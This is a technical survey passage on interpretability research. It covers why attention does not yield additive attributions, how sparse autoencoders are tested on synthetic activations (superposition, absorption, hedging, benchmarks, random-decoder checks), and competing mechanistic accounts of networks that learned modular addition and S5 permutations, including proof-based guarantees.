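The first token in the table has a value of zero and still affects the output, so no single number describes its role. An additive model gives each token a fixed weight and sums the weights. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a one-layer transformer can't represent any such model on sequences of two or more tokens, except trivial ones whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

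The proof uses a text that repeats one word. The attention weights sum to 1, so the head averages identical values and gives the same output for "good good good" as for "good". An additive model would add the word's weight each time it appears. The proof leaves out token positions, which transformers normally receive, but Leemann and colleagues report that practical models that include them behave similarly.

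LIME fits an additive surrogate, and people often read Shapley values and other attributions as if removing a token would lower the output by its score. Leemann and colleagues conclude that no set of additive scores can accurately predict how a transformer responds when tokens are removed. The classifier that Lopardo and colleagues studied is a partial exception because it also spreads attention over the empty positions in its window. When a document fills only a few positions in the window, changing one word barely affects the softmax denominator, so the output is close to additive.

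Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called SLALOM, which gives each token a value score, its effect on its own, and an importance score, which determines how much it counts when combined with other tokens. These scores correspond to uₜ and rₜ in the one-head model. For the first token in the table, SLALOM would give a value of zero and a high importance, which is enough to predict that deleting the token strengthens the effect of the others.

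Some evidence suggests that the missing value also matters in larger transformers. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compared attention with Shapley interaction values on a few sample sentences. Shapley interaction values measure the joint effect of several features. Raw attention weights correlated with these values only weakly and inconsistently. The gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights correlated more strongly, and in more layers and heads. In the one-head model, that gradient is uₜ, the part of the answer that attention alone leaves out.

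## Synthetic activations with known features: tests of sparse autoencoders

Unlike attribution methods, which score a model's inputs, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find the feature directions inside the model. Nobody has a complete list of the feature directions in a language model, so researchers test SAEs on synthetic activations built from directions they chose. The designs of the SAEs and the test data are both based on a hypothesis about how networks store features.

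### Five features in two dimensions

A space has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, but a network can store more features than that if their directions overlap. This is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in a model small enough to draw. The input x lists the values of five features, each of which is often zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses x into two numbers, h, and then tries to reconstruct it:

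- h = Wx
- x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in two dimensions. The second line measures how far h points in each direction. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

The number of features the model stores depends on how often they are present. When they are usually present, the model gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the model stores four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five, with directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon.

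Suppose the features are numbered in order around the pentagon, every direction has length 1, and only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the model gets 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its neighbours (features 2 and 5), and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. A bias of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' values and the ReLU removes the negative ones, so the output is (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). The model identifies the right feature, although the value is too low. Without a ReLU, the interference would remain, and Elhage and colleagues explain that a linear model never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

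Combinations of features can still cause errors. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. If features 1 and 3 are both present with a value of 1, the output is (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0), which misses both and includes feature 2, which is absent. But such errors are rare when each feature is absent 90% of the time, because two or more are then present in only 8% of samples. Elhage and colleagues caution that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

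### What an SAE computes

An SAE takes an activation a, computes a list of numbers z called latents, and uses them to build a reconstruction, â:

- z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)
- â = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a learned direction, and the corresponding latent gives its strength. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. The original training loss is

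‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, the L1 penalty, keeps most latents at zero. Neither term refers to the true feature directions, so it isn't obvious that training will find them.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, at the AI company Conjecture, published an early test in 2022. They generated activations from features with random directions, using twice as many features as dimensions. The features were correlated, and some occurred more often than others. They matched each true direction to the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and averaged these similarities. To their "slight surprise", the SAE recovered almost all the features. Recovery worked for values of λ spanning almost a factor of ten, and with up to eight times as many latents as features. They warned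 that when λ was too low, an SAE could reconstruct the activations well without recovering the features.

Researchers have since developed other ways to limit the number of active latents:

- **TopK** keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero.
- **BatchTopK** keeps an average of k per activation across a batch, so some activations get more than others.
- **JumpReLU** sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.
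- **Matryoshka** SAEs add a training requirement. The first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, with 32 features per dimension instead of two. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them in each sample. Features occurred independently of each other. The SAEs matched the data in size and sparsity, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8.

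When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three architectures recovered almost none, and BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200. Yet their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, whereas always guessing the average would explain 0%. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so the failures came from the other SAEs or their training. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's strict limit for each sample allows fewer alternative solutions.

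In the second version, the most common features were present in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Missing a very rare feature has little effect on the average reconstruction error, so minimizing the loss does little to make an SAE represent it.

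### Absorption

Features in real text are rarely independent. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of such hierarchies in *A is for Absorption*, using four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. One feature was present in 25% of samples and each of the others in 5%. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

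The researchers then made one of the rarer features, the child, occur only when the common one, the parent, was present. The parent's latent became inactive whenever the child was present, and the child's latent learned the sum of both features' directions. They call this feature absorption. A person looking at examples that activate the parent's latent would see the parent feature in all of them and might not notice the cases where the latent failed to activate.

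The L1 penalty causes absorption. If p and c are the parent and child directions, the activation for "short" is p + c. An SAE with the correct directions needs two latents, each with a value of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. An SAE that learns p + c as a single direction needs only one latent, so the penalty is λ, or 1.41λ if every decoder direction must have length 1. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly.

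Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, describe a continuous path between the two solutions. Let δ increase from 0 to 1:

- The parent's latent is ReLU((p − δc)·a), and its decoder direction stays at p.
- The child's latent is ReLU(c·a), and its decoder direction is c + δp.

When both features are present, the reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + (c + δp), which is p + c for every δ. The penalty is (2 − δ)λ, which falls as δ increases. With the frequencies in the four-feature test, the average penalty from these two latents falls from 0.30λ to 0.25λ. Training can therefore move from the correct solution to absorption in small steps without making the reconstruction worse. Shi and colleagues note that this doesn't prove absorption is the best solution overall.

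Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One latent detected tokens that start with S fairly well, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Removing only the "starts with S" direction from that latent's decoder made the effect disappear, so the latent had been supplying the first-letter information. Monitoring for words that start with S using only the first latent would therefore miss "short".

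### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens when an SAE has too few latents. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features, f1 and f2. When the features were independent, the latent learned f1 alone. When f2 was more likely to appear with f1 than without it, the latent could learn a mixture of the two. When f2 was less likely to appear with f1, the latent learned f1 minus some of f2. They call both effects feature hedging.

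The reconstruction error accounts for all these results. Suppose the latent is active exactly when f1 is present. The decoder's bias can then add the average amount of f2 found in samples without f1, and the latent's direction can add the difference when f1 is present. The best amount of f2 in the latent's direction is therefore the difference between two probabilities:

| Relationship | Chance of f2 with f1 | Chance of f2 without f1 | f2 mixed into the latent |
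|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| f2 only occurs with f1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

In the second row, a reconstruction that uses only f1 has an average squared error of 0.20 when f1 is present, because it misses f2 entirely in a fifth of those samples. Adding 0.2 of f2 reduces the error to 0.16. The trained SAE added slightly more, about a quarter as much f2 as f1. This fits the calculation once the encoder also responds to f2, which gives a best amount of 0.24 if the encoder and decoder share one direction.

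A stronger L1 penalty prevented hedging when the correlation was positive but weak, because responding to f2 would make the latent active more often. It didn't help in the second row, where f2 never occurs alone, or in the negatively correlated case.

It is hard to choose the width of an SAE because hedging gets worse with fewer latents and absorption gets worse with more. Matryoshka training reduces absorption because the first group of latents has to reconstruct activations without the more specific ones. But that group is in effect a very narrow SAE, so hedging increases.

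To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They measured how much larger these shifts were than shifts along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, the difference was greatest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it remained above zero with 65,536.

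### A larger benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines these difficulties in one dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent never occur together. The dataset also has weak random correlations between features. The features' base probabilities range from 0.05% to 40%, and on average 34 features are present at a time.

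The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, so it can't represent every feature separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this deliberately because they expect SAEs on language models to be narrower than the number of features too. They score each SAE on four main measures:

- explained variance
- the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions, matched one to one
- the number of different true features among the latents' closest matches, divided by the number of latents
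- F1, which combines two measures of how well a latent detects its closest feature: precision, the share of its activations that are correct, and recall, the share of the feature's occurrences it detects.

They trained each architecture at several sparsity levels, with five random seeds per level. Matryoshka SAEs had the best directions and the best F1, peaking at about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally. Simple supervised classifiers, trained with labels for the 4,096 most frequent features, had an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

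SAEs that use matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on both directions and F1. Matching pursuit picks the learned direction closest to the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between features, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance while every other architecture explained less, but their directions and F1 got worse.

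The pentagon shows how overlap can improve a reconstruction. When features 1 and 3 are equally strong, their sum points along feature 2. Matching pursuit would pick feature 2 first and reconstruct the activation perfectly with one latent, although feature 2 is absent. This would happen even if the SAE had learned all five directions correctly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five results from language models that also appear in their data:

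1. Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of latent quality despite poor reconstruction.
2. Matching-pursuit SAEs show the opposite pattern.
3. SAE latents detect concepts less well than supervised classifiers do.
4. Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision.
5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

These similarities are good evidence that the benchmark can help compare architectures, but weaker evidence that its features resemble those in a language model, since different kinds of data could produce the same five patterns. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how many features a realistic dataset should have, or how much correlation and hierarchy.

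Rankings also depend on how people train and score the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on the same benchmark and measured average cosine similarity to the closest match. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who had not tested TopK, had ranked Matryoshka first. They had modified its training to reduce the number of latents that almost never activate, which may explain part of the difference.

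The benchmark can also be used to check the tests that evaluate SAEs. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 audit by Chanin of SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs on language models. The audit included an ideal SAE with 4,096 of the true directions and exactly the right latent values. On one SAEBench measure, which checks whether removing a few latents can remove a misleading correlation, the ideal SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones, so that measure is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features.

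### Random directions on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues tested several common measures in another way, by training SAEs that could not fully learn their directions. The logic is the same as in the weight-randomization tests for attribution maps: a score that stays high without learning can't show that learning succeeded. They used activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, with three restricted versions of each SAE:

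- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights keep their random starting values, while the thresholds and decoder can change.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect concepts such as a person's profession from one or five latents. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

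| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

They also had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

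Across both models and two architectures, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than restricted ones in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The restricted SAE that comes closest differs from measure to measure, and none comes close on all of them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that restricted SAEs match fully trained ones.

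The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests, because a minimum similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, but training can still raise its similarity with that feature to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the learned directions have almost no chance of reaching a given feature exactly, but this doesn't rule out substantial learning. Their stricter version is more convincing. It requires a similarity of 0.95, which limits similarity with a new feature to about 0.3, and it still scored 0.64 on single-latent probing and 0.68 on editing.

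At the other two layers, the editing scores were all close to 0.5, even for fully trained SAEs. The score averages how well an edit changes the chosen fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit with no effect would also score about 0.5. Shi and colleagues therefore treat only layer 12 as informative for this measure.

They also point to a test that does separate trained directions from random ones. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used the task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John, and tested whether changing a few latents could have the same effect as changing a name in the prompt. SAEs with random decoder directions did much worse than trained ones. The results from frozen SAEs are therefore good evidence against relying on particular scores, but they don't show that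 SAEs learn nothing.

The same applies to TopK, which had recovered nearly all the synthetic features. On Gemma-2-2B, its restricted versions also scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success was an artefact of the synthetic data, but they also argue that these scores can't be used to tell whether an SAE has found the right features. By that argument, similar scores can't show that TopK failed to find them.

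### When activations are not sparse sums

All the synthetic datasets assume that an activation is a sum of a few fixed directions. SAEs may fail on a language model because this assumption is false. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that failures on synthetic data must come from the SAE or its training, since the data satisfy the assumption by construction. They call their benchmark a lower-bound test, because an architecture that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model.

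This argument works only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other ways. One source of difficulty is the absolute cosine similarity between each direction and its closest neighbour. For N random directions in D dimensions, this averages roughly √(2 ln N / D). (The published approximation omits the 2, but the paper's estimates come from an exact formula.) The average depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features.

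The average overlap is about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is similar to the overlap among a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. It is about 0.37 in the 100-dimensional test, which used a realistic number of features per dimension but whose features probably overlap much more than those in a language model. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder. It is plausible that realistic correlations between features would make the task harder, but not that a realistic number of dimensions would. Sparse autoencoders' low scores on SynthSAEBench are better evidence that the problem isn't limited to data with extreme overlap.

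TopK's 99.9% result shows that an SAE can find sparse directions if they exist, but not that a language model's activations consist of them. Shi and colleagues review evidence that some activations don't. For example, language models represent days of the week and months as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE might split the circle into several latents, and no single one would be the correct direction for "day of the week". Shi and colleagues note that the circle still lies in a two-dimensional subspace, so it contradicts the idea that each feature has one direction, but not superposition itself.

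An SAE can also return many latents for data with a much simpler structure. Makelov and colleagues considered points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, which one latent per cluster would describe well. According to Shi and colleagues, an SAE with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best SAE with two latents, for penalties up to about 7. The loss can therefore favour splitting one concept into many latents even when the data contain no finer distinctions.

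A known list of features may be the wrong standard for judging a sparse autoencoder on a trained network. If two properties usually occur together, the network may store them as a single direction. A latent that mixes them would count as hedging on synthetic data, but could correctly describe that network.

Researchers can use board-game models to test SAEs without assuming how the network stores its features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues of a transformer trained on records of chess games, where the board position after each move is known. The best SAEs scored 0.85 out of 1 for reconstructing the board from their latents, compared with 0.98 for supervised classifiers. SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights scored 0.01, so the latents reflected something the network had learned about the board. But the best SAEs scored only 0.48 on a measure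 of how well individual latents match individual board properties, while the classifiers again scored 0.98.

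## Small trained networks whose solution was worked out afterwards

Some networks trained in the ordinary way are small enough for people to work out what they learned. But for several well-known networks, the resulting explanation has turned out to be incomplete, disputed or probably wrong.

### Addition modulo 113

The best-known example is a transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which means that counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 30 gives 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network, which had one layer, four attention heads and 512 hidden units, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

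Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers on circles, like the hours on a clock face, and adds their angles. It uses five circles. On the first, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the previous one, and on the others the step is 35, 41, 42 or 52 113ths. On the first circle, the addition 100 + 30 goes as follows:

1. After whole turns are dropped, 100 lies at 44/113 of a turn, or 140.2°, and 30 lies at 81/113, or 258.1°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are (−0.768, 0.640) and (−0.207, −0.978).
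2. It combines them with the identity cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B, which gives 0.159 + 0.627 = 0.786. The matching identity for the sine gives 0.619. These are the coordinates of the point at 38.2°, which is the position of 17.
3. The logit of each candidate answer, meaning its raw score, is the cosine of the angle between that point and the candidate's own position. The logit for 17 is 1.

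In practice, one circle isn't enough to separate 17 from 25, which lies only 3.2° away and scores 0.998. On the other four circles, 25 scores −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If all five circles count equally, 25 totals 1.40 and 17 totals 5.

The evidence comes from Fourier transforms, which measure how strongly each frequency is present in a list of numbers. Here, each frequency corresponds to one circle.

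- **Weights:** Only six frequencies are present to any real extent in the embeddings, and later parts of the network use five of them. The weights from the hidden units to the logits are almost entirely made up of the sines and cosines of those five.
- **Activations:** For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance.
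- **Ablations:** Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, and removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%.

A sum of five cosines, one for each circle, also explains 95% of the variance in the logits. This is strong evidence that the network relies on five frequencies, but weaker evidence about how it combines the two numbers.

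### Exact weights for a simpler network

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task in a network with one hidden layer and no attention. Each hidden unit has a frequency k and two random phases, φ1 and φ2. Writing w for 2πk/p, where p is the modulus, the unit works as follows on inputs n and m:

- Its total input is cos(wn + φ1) + cos(wm + φ2).
- Its activation is the square of that total.
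- Its weight to the candidate answer q is cos(wq + φ1 + φ2).

Squaring the total produces, among other terms, cos(w(n + m) + φ1 + φ2). Multiplying this by the output weight gives ½·cos(w(n + m − q)), in which the phases cancel. For the right answer, this term is ½ at every unit, whatever its frequency. All the other terms keep a random phase, so they mostly cancel when the network adds up its units. With 100 units, the right answer gets a signal of 50 against noise of about 10, and with 10,000 units, 5,000 against about 100.

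Gromov also trained such networks by gradient descent and found that the phases in the output weights came close to φ1 + φ2. The trained networks needed fewer units than networks built from the formula to reach the same accuracy, because training produced phases that cancel better than random ones. The weights also work with ReLU units, although Gromov found that they need more of them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for a ReLU network with weights of this kind, the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows.

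Gromov's formula describes a trained network only approximately. Researchers are still studying the training process. For instance, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) develops a theory of how two-layer networks learn the task.

### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a slightly different transformer learns a different algorithm. They trained networks to add modulo 59. An ordinary one-layer transformer used the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues call the clock. In the other network, they fixed the attention to always give both numbers the same weight.

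The second network also places numbers on circles, but it averages the two positions instead of adding the angles. On a 12-hour dial, 10 and 1 lie at 300° and 30°, and their average points towards 345°. The average of 5 and 6 points towards 165°, the opposite direction. Both pairs add up to 11, and all pairs with a sum of 11 or 23 have averages on the same line through the centre. The network therefore has to identify the line, whichever side of the centre the average is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the pizza.

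The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In general, the average is shorter the further apart the two numbers are on the circle. The formulas for the logits on one circle differ by a factor that reflects this:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

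The network makes up for weak answers on one circle by using several.

| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Closeness of embeddings to circles | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Accuracy and circular embeddings do not distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. Gradient symmetricity compares a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of the two input numbers. If the network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, the gradients are the same. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the clock as needing products of the two embeddings and the pizza as starting from their sum. Symmetric gradients therefore rule out the clock, but they don't show that the network uses the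 pizza, because fixed attention makes the gradients nearly symmetric whatever the later layers do.

Distance irrelevance measures how much the logit of the correct answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by how much it varies among all pairs. It is low for a pizza, whose logits depend on that difference. Zhong and colleagues treat it as the decisive measure, although they put the boundary at 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another.

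Explained variance is a poor way to choose between the two formulas. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula explains 81% of the variance in logits constructed from the pizza formula, and vice versa. This figure follows from the pizza formula's extra factor, whose average is 2/π and whose average square is ½, so the shared variance is (2/π)² ÷ ½, or 8/π². The 95% that Nanda and colleagues found for the clock formula therefore favours the clock, but a figure near 80%, which might look like a reasonable fit, would have favoured the pizza.

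A better test is to fit the clock formula first and then measure how much the pizza formula adds. On constructed pizza logits, it adds 19 percentage points. On the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which do addition modulo 31, the pizza formula never added more than 0.12. Distance irrelevance in those networks was between 0.976 and 0.990.

The original ablations would probably not have distinguished the two algorithms either. Both rely on a few frequencies, so removing one of those frequencies damages either algorithm. Keeping only the terms that depend on a + b should even help a network that uses the pizza algorithm, because this removes the factor that weakens some of the network's answers.

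High distance irrelevance also doesn't show that attention performs the multiplication. Gromov's network has no attention, but every unit has its own pair of phases, and averaging over these phases removes nearly all the dependence on a − b. A wide network with those weights would count as a clock by this measure.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the attention gradually from fixed to fully learned. The networks switched from pizza to clock fairly sharply, and wider networks switched later. Some appeared to combine the two algorithms, but many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms these networks used. So knowing a network's task, training data and accuracy is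 not enough to know its algorithm.

### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of elements with a reversible rule for combining any two of them. Another is S5, the 120 rearrangements, or permutations, of five objects. Combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one layer of 128 ReLU units on S5. They proposed that the network uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. In this algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer. The clock is a special case in which the matrices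 are rotations.

They found that the network used two representations. The sign representation records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses 4×4 matrices. Together, the two accounted for practically all of the embeddings and 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

The evidence for the multiplication itself was weaker. In the units that handled the standard representation, the matrix of the combined permutation accounted for only 11% of the variance. Removing that part raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than guessing. But any network that gets the answers right must have activations that depend on the combined permutation, so removing that part would raise the loss under almost any algorithm.

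Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. Apart from the one-number sign representation, they found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices. Instead, each unit seemed to check one simple fact about the combined permutation, such as whether it moves the object in place 1 to place 5.

For this to happen, the first permutation has to move the object from place 1 to some intermediate place, and the second has to move it from there to place 5. The unit assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible intermediate places. It subtracts the number for the place the first permutation moves the object to, and adds the number for the place whose object the second permutation moves to place 5. If both are place 2, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. If the second permutation instead takes the object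 from place 1, the total is −2 + 4 = 2 and the unit becomes active. A negative total also means a mismatch, but the ReLU sets it to zero, so another unit with the signs reversed has to detect it.

When the unit is active, the combined permutation does not move the object from place 1 to place 5, so the network raises the logits of the permutations that don't make that move. There are 25 such pairs of places, enough to identify every permutation. For each pair, the permutations that move the object from the first place to the second form a coset. Other units use different kinds of coset.

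Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and tested their account with interventions:

| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% |
| Replace each ReLU with an absolute value | 100% |

The last change also reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts an improvement, because an absolute value detects mismatches of both signs. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account does not predict it. They also proved that counting shared cosets produces logits that correlate with those the matrix account predicts, so the original correlation could not show which account was correct.

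Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both groups had described real properties of the same units. In the standard representation, each permutation rearranges five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space. Measuring how far each arrow extends in one fixed direction gives five numbers that add up to zero, like the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example. A complete circuit has at least one unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of arrows, and uses the same fixed direction for every pair.

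This account also specifies the output weights, which the coset account largely left unspecified. It also explains why networks in the earlier results learned one of S5's two representations with 4×4 matrices much more often than the other. The common one needs five arrows and 25 units, while the other needs at least ten arrows and 100 units.

### Using a guarantee to check an explanation

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by asking how much each one helps to prove about a network's accuracy. They adapted the method from work by Gross and colleagues in 2024. Anyone can find the accuracy on S5 by running all 14,400 pairs of inputs. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee nearly the same accuracy with less computation. The check has four steps:

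1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a lower limit on the margin, the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones in a way that reduces this margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference. The real network must be right on all of them, so their share is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

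For example, if the right answer leads by at least 10 in the idealised network, and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 4, it still leads by at least 6 in the real network. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, because a false explanation produces an idealised network that differs more from the real one. In the arrow-based account, the logits depend only on how a candidate differs from the right answer, so step 2 needs only one run of the idealised network.

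Wu and colleagues applied the check to 100 networks trained on S5. Testing every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and gave a mean accuracy of 100%. The arrow account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of 50.4% on average. The guarantee was near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

On inspection, many of the failures were networks that didn't fit the arrow account. Some used different fixed directions for different pairs of arrows, and others lacked units for some pairs. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The check revealed gaps in the explanation that averaging the ablation results across all the networks could easily have missed.

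The guarantee of 0% shows that the coset account is not specific enough to support a guarantee by this route, even though the units do have the properties it describes. It does not refute the account. Wu and colleagues turned the account into a program themselves, and had to make worst-case assumptions about everything it left open. They concede that some of those assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

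The interventions gave only weak support for the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account could not be right, and the results again appeared to support it. An intervention can count strongly against an explanation if it fails, but its success may be equally compatible with a rival explanation. A tight guarantee is better evidence because it limits the total effect of everything the explanation leaves out. But it requires a precise definition of the right output, which is available for S5 but not for most of what a language model does.

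### Splitting the weights into components

In the cases so far, people worked out the networks by hand. Parameter decomposition tries to automate part of that work. Sparse autoencoders split activations, but this method splits the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and look for several lists, called components, that meet three conditions:

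- The components add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible are necessary for any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible, in that it involves few layers and few directions within each layer.

One network in *Toy Models of Superposition* stores five features in two dimensions. A correct decomposition of this network has five components, each containing one feature's column of the weight matrix and zeros elsewhere. When only feature 1 is present, the network needs only the component for feature 1.

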